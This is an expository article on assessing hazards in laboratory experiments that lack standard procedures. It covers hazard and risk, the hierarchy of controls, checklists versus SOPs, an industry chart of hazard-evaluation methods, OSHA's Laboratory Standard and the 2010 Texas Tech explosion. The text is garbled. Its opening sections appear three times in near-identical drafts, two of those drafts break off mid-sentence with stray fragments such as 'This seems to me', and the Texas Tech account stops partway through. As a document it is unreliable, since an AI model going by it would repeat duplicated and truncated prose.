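# Hazard assessment for novel experiments without standard procedures

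## What hazard assessment is, and where standard procedures stop working

Hazard assessment means identifying what could go wrong in an experiment, judging how likely and how severe it would be, and choosing protections before anyone starts. For work that people repeat, most of the effort comes once, when someone thinks the task through and writes a safe procedure for others to follow. An experiment that nobody has run before has no such procedure, so the people planning it have to work out the dangers from what they know of the materials, the equipment and each other, which may not be enough to identify every serious hazard.

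### Hazards, risks and controls

Much of the vocabulary of hazard assessment comes from chemistry. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) defines a hazard as a potential for harm. That potential may lie in an agent, such as a corrosive acid or a pathogen; a condition, such as high pressure or a cluttered bench; or an activity, such as heating a mixture or making a larger batch of it. According to the society's task force, people spot agents and conditions fairly easily but have more trouble recognizing the hazards of an activity. This is a problem for research, where the activity is often the new part.

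Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An unlikely event that could kill someone is a higher risk than an equally unlikely event that would make someone ill for a day. A control is a device, limit or practice that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

The American Chemical Society distinguishes hazard from risk, which are synonyms in ordinary speech, using the example of benzene, a common solvent that causes cancer in humans. Nothing a chemist does will make benzene less carcinogenic, so the only way to remove the hazard is to remove the benzene. The risk depends on how much benzene reaches the body. Very little does if the chemist uses a small amount inside a working fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user), wears suitable gloves and avoids contact, so the risk is low.

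Benzene also burns, and the fire risk depends heavily on the amount. A few millilitres hold little fuel, so it may be enough to work away from heat sources and keep the bench free of clutter when pouring. Filling small bottles from a 55-gallon drum makes a fire both more likely and more serious, and exposes the worker to more vapour. That task calls for stronger ventilation, protection against sparks, electrical grounding, spill protection, skin and respiratory protection, and extra training.

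Safety specialists rank controls in what they call the hierarchy of controls, and they consider them in this order:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard, for instance by replacing benzene with a less dangerous solvent.
2. Engineering controls: put equipment between the hazard and the person, such as a fume hood.
3. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, restricted access and written procedures.
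4. Personal protective equipment: gloves, goggles, respirators and flame-resistant coats.

The ranking follows from how much each control depends on someone remembering to do something. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2011 case study, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, notes that protective equipment works only if a person picks the right item and wears it every time. A fume hood depends less on its user, and no one has to remember precautions for a solvent that isn't in the building.

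Written procedures are third on this list, just above goggles. However good they are, they too depend on people reading, understanding and following them.

### What a procedure and a checklist do

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written series of steps for doing a task correctly and safely. Laboratories typically write SOPs for repetitive work with known hazards, where skipping a step or doing it wrong could injure someone or ruin something.

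A checklist is less detailed and guards against lapses of memory and attention. It has two main designs. The American Chemical Society calls a checklist "process-based" when it covers the steps of one well-defined task. The model is physician Peter Pronovost's list of five critical steps for preventing infection when placing lines into intensive care patients. A "behavior-based" checklist covers a broader range of work, including tasks that are not yet fully defined. Its items are questions about types of danger, such as whether the work will involve acutely toxic, explosive or pyrophoric materials (ones that catch fire in air). If the answer is yes, particular controls are required.

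SOPs and process-based checklists rest on the assumptions that their writers know the steps of a task, know how those steps fail, and expect people to repeat the task. *Hazard Analysis Technique Selection Handouts* (Curran, 2016), which condenses a standard industrial manual, describes a checklist as a list of known hazards, design deficiencies and incidents, so someone must have found each item before it could be listed.

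Repetition also matters because a good checklist takes several drafts. The American Chemical Society advises trying it in the laboratory with the researchers who will use it, revising it, and testing it again until it works. A team about to do an experiment once, for the first time, can't do that because it would be testing the checklist and the experiment together.

Behavior-based checklists depend less on knowing the steps in advance, which answers the complaint that checklists suit only routine work. However, the people who write them must still foresee the range of hazards. If a danger falls outside every category they thought of, the user will answer no to every question and the checklist will not identify it.

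### Routine, modified and new work

How much these assumptions matter depends on the experiment. In routine work, a chemist makes the same compound from the same ingredients, in the same amounts and glassware as before. An SOP works well here because earlier runs have exposed many of the mistakes, and the written steps let a new student benefit from that experience.

In modified work, the chemist keeps most of the procedure but changes part of it, such as the solvent, or uses a starting material with one extra functional group (a cluster of atoms that affects how a molecule reacts). This is deceptively dangerous because an SOP exists and appears to apply. The American Chemical Society traces many accidents and injuries to changes in the work or its hazards that people failed to recognise. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, an assessment of the society's guide, notes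 that the guide gives practical examples of changes that might call for a fresh hazard analysis. Researchers need such examples because they may not recognise which changes matter.

An entirely new experiment involves materials, equipment, a scale or a combination of steps that no tested procedure covers. There may be no existing procedure to modify, or only procedures for distantly related work.

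Modified work is hard to distinguish from new work, especially when the material has a familiar name. Titanium dioxide, for example, is a common white pigment. Chemical suppliers provide a safety data sheet, which describes a product's dangers and how to handle it. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) warns that the sheet for nano-size titanium dioxide may omit the particular toxicity of such ultrafine particles. A researcher could therefore read the correct sheet and still miss the hazard, which comes from the size of the particles.

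### How an experiment passes a checklist and still goes wrong

A checklist can fail even with a common material such as nitrogen. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, doesn't burn, and reacts with very little, which is why laboratories use it.

Suppose a materials scientist wants to open an ultrahigh-vacuum chamber, a sealed, windowed vessel from which pumps have removed nearly all the gas. To open it, the scientist must let in nitrogen until the pressure inside matches the pressure in the room. Before starting, the scientist checks nitrogen against the categories in the American Chemical Society's assessment tool for high-hazard chemicals. These include substances that are explosive, unstable, pyrophoric, reactive with water, highly toxic, carcinogenic or toxic to reproduction. The scientist correctly finds that nitrogen fits none of them.

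The window can withstand the air of the room pressing inward on a vacuum, but only modest pressure from inside. If the nitrogen keeps flowing after the pressures have equalized, the window can blow out and could severely injure anyone standing in front of it. The society, which uses this case as a teaching example, recommends a pressure-relief device on the nitrogen line, chosen based on the pressure at which the window fails and the pressure the backfill needs.

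The chemical tool is meant to cover one chemical in one use, and laboratories are meant to pair it with a broader assessment, so the missed fault isn't due to that tool alone. The broader checklists have sections on compressed gases and physical hazards, but they catch the fault only if someone has already thought of the window and written an item about excess pressure inside the chamber. The society's own example identifies the fault with an open question: what if the nitrogen backfill exceeds atmospheric pressure?

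Once a laboratory has learned this, it can add the item to its checklist, which will protect everyone who fills the chamber afterwards but not the first person to encounter the problem.

### Which methods industry recommends at which stage

Chemical companies have faced a version of this difficulty for decades, since every plant begins as research. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, compares 12 methods of finding hazards in its *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduced a shortened chart from that book, which shows whether each of seven methods is recommended at various stages in the life of a process, including four that bear on novelty.

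| Method | Research and development | Pilot plant | Routine operation | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What-if analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What-if analysis with checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HazOp | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

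A safety review inspects a design or plant against existing requirements. Relative ranking scores hazards on an index so that people know which to study first. A preliminary hazard analysis uses whatever limited information exists to list hazards and generic dangerous situations. What-if analysis is structured brainstorming about what could go wrong at each step and what would follow. In a hazard and operability analysis (HazOp), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to each part of a process.

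For research and development, the Center recommends what-if analysis but not checklists, HazOp, or even what-if analysis combined with a checklist. All four methods are acceptable at the pilot plant, a small trial version of the eventual factory.

The chart doesn't give reasons, but the methods' requirements suggest one. HazOp, as Curran summarises it, needs extremely detailed drawings of pipes and instruments, and a highly skilled team that may spend 13 to 86 days on it. A preliminary hazard analysis needs limited information and one or two experienced analysts. Researchers at the start of a project have no detailed drawings, because they have not yet decided what to build. By the pilot stage they have a design and some experience of how the process goes wrong. Checklists fit best at the end of this progression. *Seven Columns, Seven Questions*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers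 (AIChE), calls them ideal for common off-the-shelf equipment such as boilers and chillers.

I would not push the chart too hard, one might say, since it describes industry.

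## What hazard assessment is, and where standard procedures stop working

Hazard assessment means finding out what could go wrong in an experiment, judging how bad and how likely it would be, and choosing protections before anyone starts. Chemists, biologists, physicists and engineers all do some version of it. For work that people repeat, most of the effort comes once, when someone works out a safe procedure and writes it down for others to follow. An experiment that nobody has run before has no such procedure, so the people planning it have to work out the dangers from what they know about the materials, the equipment and their colleagues, and they may not know enough.

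### Hazards, risks and controls

Much of the vocabulary comes from chemistry. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) defines a hazard as a potential for harm, which may come from an agent (such as a corrosive acid or a pathogen), a condition (such as high pressure or a cluttered bench), or an activity (such as heating a mixture or making a larger batch of it). People spot hazardous agents and conditions fairly easily, but the hazards of an activity are harder to spot, which is a problem in research because the activity is often the new part.

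Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An unlikely event that could kill someone is a higher risk than an equally unlikely event that would make someone ill for a day. A control is a device, limit or practice that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

The American Chemical Society uses benzene, a solvent that causes cancer in humans, to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The hazard is benzene's ability to cause cancer, and the only way to remove that hazard is to stop using benzene. The risk depends on exposure. If a chemist uses a small amount inside a working fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user), wears suitable gloves and avoids contact, little or no benzene reaches the body and the risk is low.

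Benzene is also flammable, and the fire risk depends heavily on the amount. A few millilitres hold little fuel, so it may be enough to keep heat sources away while pouring and keep the bench uncluttered. Filling small containers from a 55-gallon drum makes a fire both more likely and more serious, and the worker is also more likely to breathe the vapour. That task requires stronger ventilation, protection against sparks, electrical grounding, spill protection, skin and respiratory protection, and extra training.

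Safety specialists rank controls in what they call the hierarchy of controls, and they consider them in this order:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard, for instance by replacing benzene with a less dangerous solvent.
2. Engineering controls: put equipment between the hazard and the person, such as a fume hood.
3. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, restricted access and written procedures.
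4. Personal protective equipment: gloves, goggles, respirators and flame-resistant coats.

The ranking reflects how much each control depends on someone remembering to do something. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* explains that protective equipment comes last because it works only if a person picks the right item and wears it every time. A fume hood depends less on its user, and if a solvent isn't in the building, nobody has to remember any precautions for it.

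Written procedures are third on this list, just above goggles. Even good procedures protect people only when people read, understand and follow them.

### What a procedure and a checklist do

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written series of steps for doing a task correctly and safely. Laboratories typically write SOPs for repetitive work with known hazards, where a missed step could injure someone or ruin something.

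A checklist is less detailed and guards against lapses of memory and attention. It comes in two main designs. The American Chemical Society calls a checklist "process-based" when it covers the steps of one well-defined task. The model for this design is the list of five critical steps that the physician Peter Pronovost drew up to prevent infection when placing lines into patients in intensive care. A "behavior-based" checklist covers a broader range of work, including tasks not yet fully defined. Its items concern types of danger, such as whether the work will involve acutely toxic, explosive or pyrophoric materials (ones that catch fire in air). If the answer is yes, particular controls apply.

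SOPs and process-based checklists assume that their writers know the steps of a task and how those steps fail, and that people will repeat the task. Checklists depend on known failures because each item records a problem someone has already found. *Hazard Analysis Technique Selection Handouts* (Curran, 2016), a digest of a standard industrial manual, describes a checklist as a list of known hazards, design deficiencies and incidents.

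Repetition also matters because a good checklist takes several drafts. The American Chemical Society advises developers to try a checklist in the laboratory with the researchers who will use it, then revise and retest it until it works. A team doing an experiment for the first time can't do this, because it would be testing the checklist and the experiment at the same time.

Behavior-based checklists rely less on knowing the steps in advance, so they answer the complaint that checklists suit only routine work. However, their authors must still foresee the range of hazards. If a danger falls outside every category they thought of, the user will answer no to every question and the checklist will miss it.

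### Routine, modified and new work

How much these assumptions matter depends on the experiment. In routine work, a chemist makes the same compound as before, from the same ingredients, in the same amounts and glassware. An SOP works well here because earlier runs have exposed many of the mistakes, and the written steps help a new student avoid them.

In modified work, the chemist keeps most of the procedure but changes part of it, such as the solvent, or uses a starting material with one extra functional group (a cluster of atoms that affects how a molecule reacts). This is deceptively risky because the existing SOP still appears to apply. The American Chemical Society attributes many accidents and injuries to unrecognised changes. Its guide therefore includes practical examples of changes that might require a new hazard analysis. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*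 highlights these examples in its assessment of the guide.

In an entirely new experiment, the materials, scale, equipment or combination of steps has no tested procedure. There may be no existing procedure to modify, or only procedures for loosely related work.

Modified work can be hard to tell from new work, especially when the material has a familiar name. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals provide a safety data sheet, which describes a product's dangers and how to handle it. Titanium dioxide, for example, is a common white pigment, but the National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) warns that the sheet for its nano-size form may leave out the particular toxicity of such ultrafine particles. A researcher could therefore read the correct sheet and still miss a hazard that comes from particle size.

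### How an experiment passes a checklist and still goes wrong

A checklist can fail even for a material as ordinary as nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and doesn't burn. Laboratories use nitrogen because it reacts with so little.

Suppose a materials scientist wants to open an ultrahigh-vacuum chamber, a sealed, windowed vessel from which pumps have removed nearly all the gas. To do this, the scientist lets in nitrogen until the pressure inside matches the pressure in the room. Before starting, the scientist uses the categories in the American Chemical Society's assessment tool for high-hazard chemicals to check whether nitrogen is explosive, unstable, pyrophoric, reactive with water, highly toxic, a carcinogen or a reproductive toxin. The scientist correctly answers no to all of these.

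The window can withstand atmospheric pressure from outside when there is a vacuum inside, but it can withstand only modest pressure from inside. If nitrogen keeps flowing after the pressures equalize, the window can blow out and severely injure anyone standing in front of it. The society, which uses this case for teaching, recommends a pressure-relief device on the nitrogen line, chosen based on the pressure at which the window fails and the pressure required for the backfill.

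The chemical tool alone shouldn't be blamed for missing the fault, because it is meant to cover a specific use of one chemical and to be paired with a broader assessment. The broader checklists have sections on compressed gases and physical hazards, but users can't rely on those headings to find the fault. Someone must have written an item about excess pressure inside the chamber, and to write it they must already have thought of the window. The society's own example identifies the fault through an open question: what if the nitrogen backfill exceeds atmospheric pressure?

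Once a laboratory has learned this, it can add the item to its checklist, which will help everyone who fills the chamber afterwards but not the first person to meet the problem.

### Which methods industry recommends at which stage

Chemical companies have faced a version of this difficulty for decades, because a new process usually begins as research. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, describes 12 methods of evaluating hazards in its 550-page *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduced a shortened chart from that book, which shows whether seven of the methods are recommended for various kinds of industrial work, four of which involve novelty.

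| Method | Research and development | Pilot plant | Routine operation | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What-if analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What-if analysis with checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HazOp | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

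A safety review checks a design or plant against existing requirements. Relative ranking scores hazards on an index to show which to study first. A preliminary hazard analysis lists hazards and generic dangerous situations from the limited information available. What-if analysis is structured brainstorming about what could go wrong at each step and what would follow. In HazOp, short for hazard and operability analysis, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to each part of a process.

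For research and development, the Center recommends what-if analysis, but not checklists, HazOp, or what-if analysis combined with a checklist. All of these methods become acceptable at the pilot plant, a small trial version of the eventual factory.

The chart gives no reasons, but the methods' requirements suggest one. HazOp, as Curran summarises it, needs extremely detailed pipe and instrument drawings and a highly skilled team, and may take 13 to 86 days. A preliminary hazard analysis needs limited information and one or two experienced analysts. Researchers at the start of a project have no detailed drawings because they have not yet decided what to build. By the pilot stage they have a design and some experience of how the process can go wrong. Checklists work best for equipment that everybody already understands. *Seven Columns, Seven Questions*, from the American Institute of Chemical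 Engineers (AIChE), calls them ideal for off-the-shelf items such as boilers and chillers.

A method rated "not recommended" can still be useful. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2009 paper by Zakzeski about an academic laboratory whose researchers learned to do HazOp themselves. The board also cautions that industrial guidelines may need to be modified to suit a university. AIChE gives some of the reasons in its magazine for engineers. Research involves smaller quantities than a plant, but the operators stand closer, the equipment is new, and little is established about the process. The people doing the analysis also often have less practice, and their assessments tend to be less thorough.

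### Why laboratories should keep writing procedures anyway

SOPs are still useful here because even a very new experiment consists largely of familiar steps, such as moving a gas cylinder, weighing a powder and disposing of waste. People have been hurt doing all of these, and written procedures preserve the lessons of those accidents. The American Chemical Society also lists practical advantages of checklists. Researchers already know how to use them, and an institution that gives every laboratory the same one can compare the answers and spend its limited money and time where the risks are highest.

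The better argument is that writing a sound SOP requires someone to go through the experiment step by step, look for where each step could fail, and then consider the steps in combination. The society's template includes a column where the researcher asks a second time what could go wrong and prepares a Plan B.

Its worked example is a student who wants to use carbon monoxide, a toxic and flammable gas, in a process new to the laboratory. The analysis identifies obvious hazards such as leaks and sparks, but also risks related to the student's experience and English. The student is fairly new, has limited English, and might misunderstand the safety instructions or be unable to call for help. The resulting advice includes ordering the smallest amount of gas needed and practising with harmless materials or on a smaller scale. The SOP is written only after all of this.

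So the analysis can help with a new experiment even though a finished SOP from another experiment may not. The template has a row for unknown effects, with newly synthesised materials and untested equipment as examples. The advice is to assume increased risk, have experts review the plan, monitor continuously and install a means of shutting down. This is sensible, but researchers can't use it to predict what the unknown effect will be.

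The American Chemical Society considers this method the most tedious of its five, so it suggests that people learn simpler ones first and wants supervisors to review beginners' work. When something changes, the researcher has to reconsider every step, and the assessment may still miss a hazard. Checklists have a less obvious problem, because users tend to treat the listed questions as the whole assessment. A yes or no answer also doesn't show how serious a hazard is.

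### Why the law leaves procedures to each laboratory

In the 1980s, American regulators found that their standard rules did not suit laboratories. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had until then controlled dangerous chemicals through exposure limits and rules for particular substances. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this worked well in factories, where workers worked with large quantities of a chemical in standardised, continuous or repetitive processes. Laboratory workers handled smaller amounts of more kinds of chemicals, and both the chemicals and the procedures kept changing. The American Chemical Society was instrumental in establishing that laboratories differed enough to need their own rules.

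OSHA's answer was the Laboratory Standard of 1990. It requires each employer to write a chemical hygiene plan, a document that sets out the laboratory's own protective practices, and gives the employer flexibility over what those practices are. This seems to me

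## What hazard assessment is, and where standard procedures stop working

Hazard assessment means identifying what could go wrong in an experiment, judging how likely and how serious it would be, and choosing protections before work starts. For repeated work, most of the effort comes once, when someone thinks the task through and writes a safe procedure for others to follow. A new experiment has no such procedure, so the people planning it have to work out the dangers from what they know about the materials, the equipment and the people involved, and they may not know enough.

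### Hazards, risks and controls

Much of the vocabulary comes from chemistry. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) defines a hazard as a potential for harm. That potential may lie in an agent, such as a corrosive acid or a pathogen; a condition, such as high pressure or a cluttered bench; or an activity, such as heating a mixture or making a larger batch of it. People find hazardous agents and conditions fairly easy to spot, but the hazards of an activity are harder to recognize, which is a problem in research because the activity is often new.

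Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. An event that could kill someone is a higher risk than an equally likely event that would make someone ill for a day. A control is a device, limit or practice that makes the harm less likely or less severe.

The American Chemical Society explains the difference between hazard and risk using benzene, a solvent that causes cancer in humans. The hazard is a property of benzene itself, so a chemist can remove it only by removing the benzene. The risk depends on exposure, which the chemist can reduce. If the chemist uses a small amount inside a working fume hood (a ventilated enclosure that draws vapour away from the user), wears suitable gloves and avoids contact, little or no benzene reaches the body and the risk is low.

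Benzene is also flammable, and the fire risk depends heavily on the amount. A few millilitres hold little fuel, so it may be enough to do the pouring on an uncluttered bench, away from heat sources. Filling small containers from a 55-gallon drum makes a fire more likely and more serious, and the worker is more likely to breathe the vapour. This task calls for stronger ventilation, protection against sparks, electrical grounding, spill protection, skin and respiratory protection, and extra training.

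Safety specialists rank controls in what they call the hierarchy of controls, and they consider them in this order:

1. Elimination: remove the hazard, for instance by replacing benzene with a less dangerous solvent.
2. Engineering controls: put equipment between the hazard and the person, such as a fume hood.
3. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, restricted access and written procedures.
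4. Personal protective equipment: gloves, goggles, respirators and flame-resistant coats.

The ranking reflects how much each control depends on someone remembering to do something. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* explains that protective equipment comes last because it works only if a person picks the right item and wears it every time. A fume hood depends less on its user, and eliminating a hazardous solvent removes that dependence entirely.

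Written procedures are third on this list, just above goggles. Even good ones protect people only when people read, understand and follow them.

### What a procedure and a checklist do

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written series of steps for doing a task correctly and safely. Laboratories typically write SOPs for repetitive work with known hazards, where a missed step could injure someone or ruin something.

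A checklist is less detailed and guards against lapses of memory and attention. It comes in two main designs. The American Chemical Society calls a checklist "process-based" when it covers the steps of one well-defined task. Its model is the physician Peter Pronovost's list of five critical steps for preventing infection when placing lines into intensive care patients. A "behavior-based" checklist covers a broader range of work, including tasks that nobody has fully defined yet. The user answers questions about types of danger, such as whether the work will involve acutely toxic, explosive or pyrophoric materials (ones that catch fire in air), and a yes triggers particular controls.

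SOPs and process-based checklists rest on three assumptions: their writers know the steps, they know how the steps fail, and they expect people to repeat the task. Checklists depend on the second assumption because each item is a problem that someone has already found. *Hazard Analysis Technique Selection Handouts* (Curran, 2016), a digest of a standard industrial manual, describes a checklist as a list of known hazards, design deficiencies and incidents.

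Checklists also depend on repetition because a good one takes several drafts. The American Chemical Society advises developers to try a checklist in the laboratory with the researchers who will use it, then revise and retest it until it works. A team running an experiment for the first time can't do that, because it would be testing the checklist and the experiment together.

Behavior-based checklists don't require anyone to know every step in advance, which addresses the complaint that checklists suit only routine work. But the people who write them still have to foresee the range of hazards. If a danger falls outside every category they thought of, the user will answer no to every question.

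### Routine, modified and new work

How much these assumptions matter depends on the experiment. In routine work, a chemist makes the same compound with the same ingredients, amounts and glassware as before. An SOP works well here because earlier runs have exposed many of the mistakes, and the written steps pass that experience on to new students.

In modified work, the chemist keeps most of the procedure but uses, for example, a different solvent or a starting material with one extra functional group (a cluster of atoms that affects how a molecule reacts). This is deceptively risky because an SOP exists and appears to apply. The American Chemical Society traces many accidents and injuries to changes that people failed to recognise. Its guide therefore includes practical examples of changes that might require a new hazard analysis. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*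 notes these examples in its assessment of the guide.

In an entirely new experiment, no tested procedure exists for the materials, scale, equipment or combination of steps. There may be no procedure to modify, or only procedures for distantly related work.

It can be hard to tell modified work from new work, especially when a material has a familiar name. Titanium dioxide, for example, is a common white pigment. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals provide safety data sheets, which describe a product's dangers and how to handle it. The National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) warns that the sheet for nano-size titanium dioxide may leave out the particular toxicity of such ultrafine particles. A researcher can therefore read the correct sheet and still miss a hazard that comes from particle size.

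### How an experiment passes a checklist and still goes wrong

A checklist can fail even with a material as ordinary as nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and doesn't burn. Laboratories use it because it reacts with so little.

A materials scientist might need to open an ultrahigh-vacuum chamber, a sealed, windowed vessel from which pumps have removed nearly all the gas. To do this, the scientist would let in nitrogen until the pressure inside matched the pressure in the room. Before starting, the scientist would check nitrogen against the categories in the American Chemical Society's assessment tool for high-hazard chemicals. These cover substances that are explosive, unstable, pyrophoric, reactive with water, highly toxic, carcinogenic or toxic to reproduction. The scientist would correctly conclude that nitrogen is none of these.

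The window can withstand room air pressing inward on a vacuum, but only modest pressure from inside. If nitrogen keeps flowing after the pressures equalize, the window can blow out and severely injure anyone standing in front of it. The society, which uses this case for teaching, recommends a pressure-relief device on the nitrogen line, chosen based on the pressure at which the window fails and the pressure needed for the backfill.

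The chemical tool is not solely to blame for missing the fault, since it covers a specific use of one chemical and is meant to be paired with a broader assessment. The broader checklists have sections on compressed gases and physical hazards, but these catch the fault only if someone has written an item about excess pressure inside the chamber. To write that item, they must already have thought of the window. In the society's own example, an open question leads to the fault: what if the nitrogen backfill exceeds atmospheric pressure?

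Once a laboratory has learned this, it can add the item to its checklist, which will help everyone who fills the chamber afterwards but not the first person to meet the problem.

### Which methods industry recommends at which stage

Chemical companies have faced a similar difficulty for decades, because a new process usually begins as research. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, presents 12 methods of evaluating hazards in its *Guidelines for Hazard Evaluation Procedures*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduced a shortened chart from that book, which marks seven of the methods as "recommended" or "not recommended" for various kinds of industrial work, four of which are relevant to novel processes.

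| Method | Research and development | Pilot plant | Routine operation | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative ranking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What-if analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What-if analysis with checklist | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HazOp | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

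A safety review is an inspection of a design or plant against existing requirements. Relative ranking assigns hazards index scores to show which to study first. A preliminary hazard analysis lists hazards and generic dangerous situations based on the limited information available. What-if analysis is structured brainstorming about what could go wrong at each step and what would follow. In HazOp (hazard and operability analysis), a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "no" to each part of a process.

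The Center recommends what-if analysis for research and development, but not checklists, HazOp, or what-if analysis combined with a checklist. All of these become acceptable at the pilot plant, a small trial version of the eventual factory.

The chart doesn't include reasons for this, but one may be that the methods need different amounts of information and expertise. According to Curran, HazOp needs extremely detailed drawings of pipes and instruments, and a highly skilled team that may take 13 to 86 days. A preliminary hazard analysis needs limited information and one or two experienced analysts. Researchers at the start of a project have no detailed drawings because they have not yet decided what to build. By the pilot stage, they have a design and some experience of what goes wrong with the process. Checklists work best for familiar equipment. *Seven Columns, Seven Questions*, from the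 American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), calls them ideal for off-the-shelf items such as boilers and chillers.

A method that is not recommended can still be useful. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites a 2009 paper by Zakzeski about an academic laboratory whose researchers learned to do HazOp themselves, but it also cautions that industrial guidelines may need to be modified for universities. AIChE gives some of the reasons in its magazine for engineers. Research involves smaller quantities than a plant, but the operators stand closer, the equipment is new, and there is little established knowledge of the process. The people doing the analysis also often have less practice at it, and their assessments tend to be less thorough.

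### Why laboratories should keep writing procedures anyway

SOPs are still useful because even a very new experiment consists largely of old steps, such as moving a gas cylinder, weighing a powder and disposing of waste. Each of these can go wrong in well-known ways, and written procedures preserve the precautions that earlier workers learned. Checklists also have practical advantages, according to the American Chemical Society. Researchers already know how to use them, and an institution that gives every laboratory the same checklist can compare the answers and spend its limited money and time where the risks are highest.

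The better argument is that writing a sound SOP requires someone to go through the experiment step by step, look for where each step could fail, and then consider the steps in combination. The society's template includes a column where the researcher asks again what could go wrong and prepares a Plan B.

Its worked example is a student who wants to use carbon monoxide, a toxic and flammable gas, in a new process. The analysis identifies expected hazards such as leaks and sparks. It also considers the risks from the student's inexperience and limited English, since the student might misunderstand the safety instructions and be unable to summon help. The advice includes ordering the smallest amount of gas that will do, and practising with harmless materials or on a smaller scale. The SOP is written last, based on this work.

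So the analysis can help with a new experiment even where a finished SOP borrowed from another experiment would not. The template has a row for unknown effects, with newly synthesised materials and untested equipment as examples. The advice there is to assume increased risk, have experts review the plan, monitor continuously and install a means of shutting down. These precautions are sensible, but they don't identify the unknown effect in advance.

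According to the American Chemical Society, developing an SOP this way takes more time and expertise than the other four methods in its guide. It suggests that people learn simpler methods first and that supervisors review the results. It also notes that the researcher has to reconsider every step when something changes, and may still miss a hazard. Checklists have a less obvious problem because users tend to treat the listed questions as the whole assessment. A yes or no answer also doesn't show how serious a hazard is.

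### Why the law leaves procedures to each laboratory

In the 1980s, American regulators found that their standard rules did not suit laboratories. Until then, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had controlled dangerous chemicals through rules for particular substances and limits on exposure. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, this worked well in factories because workers there met large quantities of a chemical in standardised, continuous or repetitive processes. Laboratory workers handled smaller amounts of more kinds of chemicals, and both the chemicals and the procedures could change often. The chemists' professional society that later wrote the 2015 guide helped to establish that laboratories needed different rules.

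OSHA responded with the Laboratory Standard of 1990, which requires each employer to write a chemical hygiene plan. The plan sets out the laboratory's protective practices, which the employer chooses. OSHA probably had little alternative, since a federal agency cannot write procedures for experiments that nobody has designed yet.

The employer often can't either. The National Research Council observes that most chemical hygiene plans contain only general procedures for handling chemicals, so anyone planning an experiment has to look elsewhere for the properties of the particular substances they will use.

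The standard also has a gap in its coverage of physical hazards, such as explosives, flammable liquids and compressed gases. It concentrates on health hazards, the harm that chemicals do when people breathe, swallow or touch them, and covers physical hazards only as part of training. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no requirement to evaluate physical hazards before starting work. OSHA knew that the plans would not cover every laboratory hazard, but believed that training and its other safety regulations would protect people well enough. Texas Tech University had modelled its own plan on the standard, and the plan had the same gap when a compound detonated in one of the university's chemistry laboratories in January 2010.

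## The 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University

The compound was an explosive that two graduate students had made for a government research programme. Texas Tech had joined the programme, Awareness and Localization of Explosives-Related Threats (ALERT), in October 2008. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security funded it through Northeastern University. Texas Tech was to make and test new explosives that might become a security threat, so that others could work out how to detect them. The professors responsible for the research, called principal investigators (PIs), were the chemist Louisa Hope-Weeks and the chemical engineer Brandon Weeks.

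The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone for them, had never investigated a university laboratory accident before this one. Its October 2011 case study gives the fullest account. *Texas Tech Lessons* (Kemsley, 2010) uses police and university documents from a public records request, which add details that are sometimes hard to reconcile with the board's account.

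### From a spoken limit to a 10-gram batch

The PIs wanted students to make no more than 100 milligrams of an explosive at a time. They told some students this and assumed that senior students would tell the newer ones, but nobody wrote it down. According to the case study, none of the students interviewed knew of a strict 100 mg limit. They thought the rule was to make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 mg. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's press release, *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011), instead says that "few" students believed there was a strict limit, and Kemsley reports that Hope-Weeks had told the two students about it. The two may therefore have heard the number without taking it as a rule.

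The senior student, who was in his fifth year, had joined the project about a year earlier with no experience of explosives and prepared by reading the literature on his own. In December 2009, he and a first-year student he was training began making the compound in batches of 50 to 300 mg. They needed several batches for their tests and worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once, a hundred times the PIs' limit. They didn't ask the PIs, and no rule required them to.

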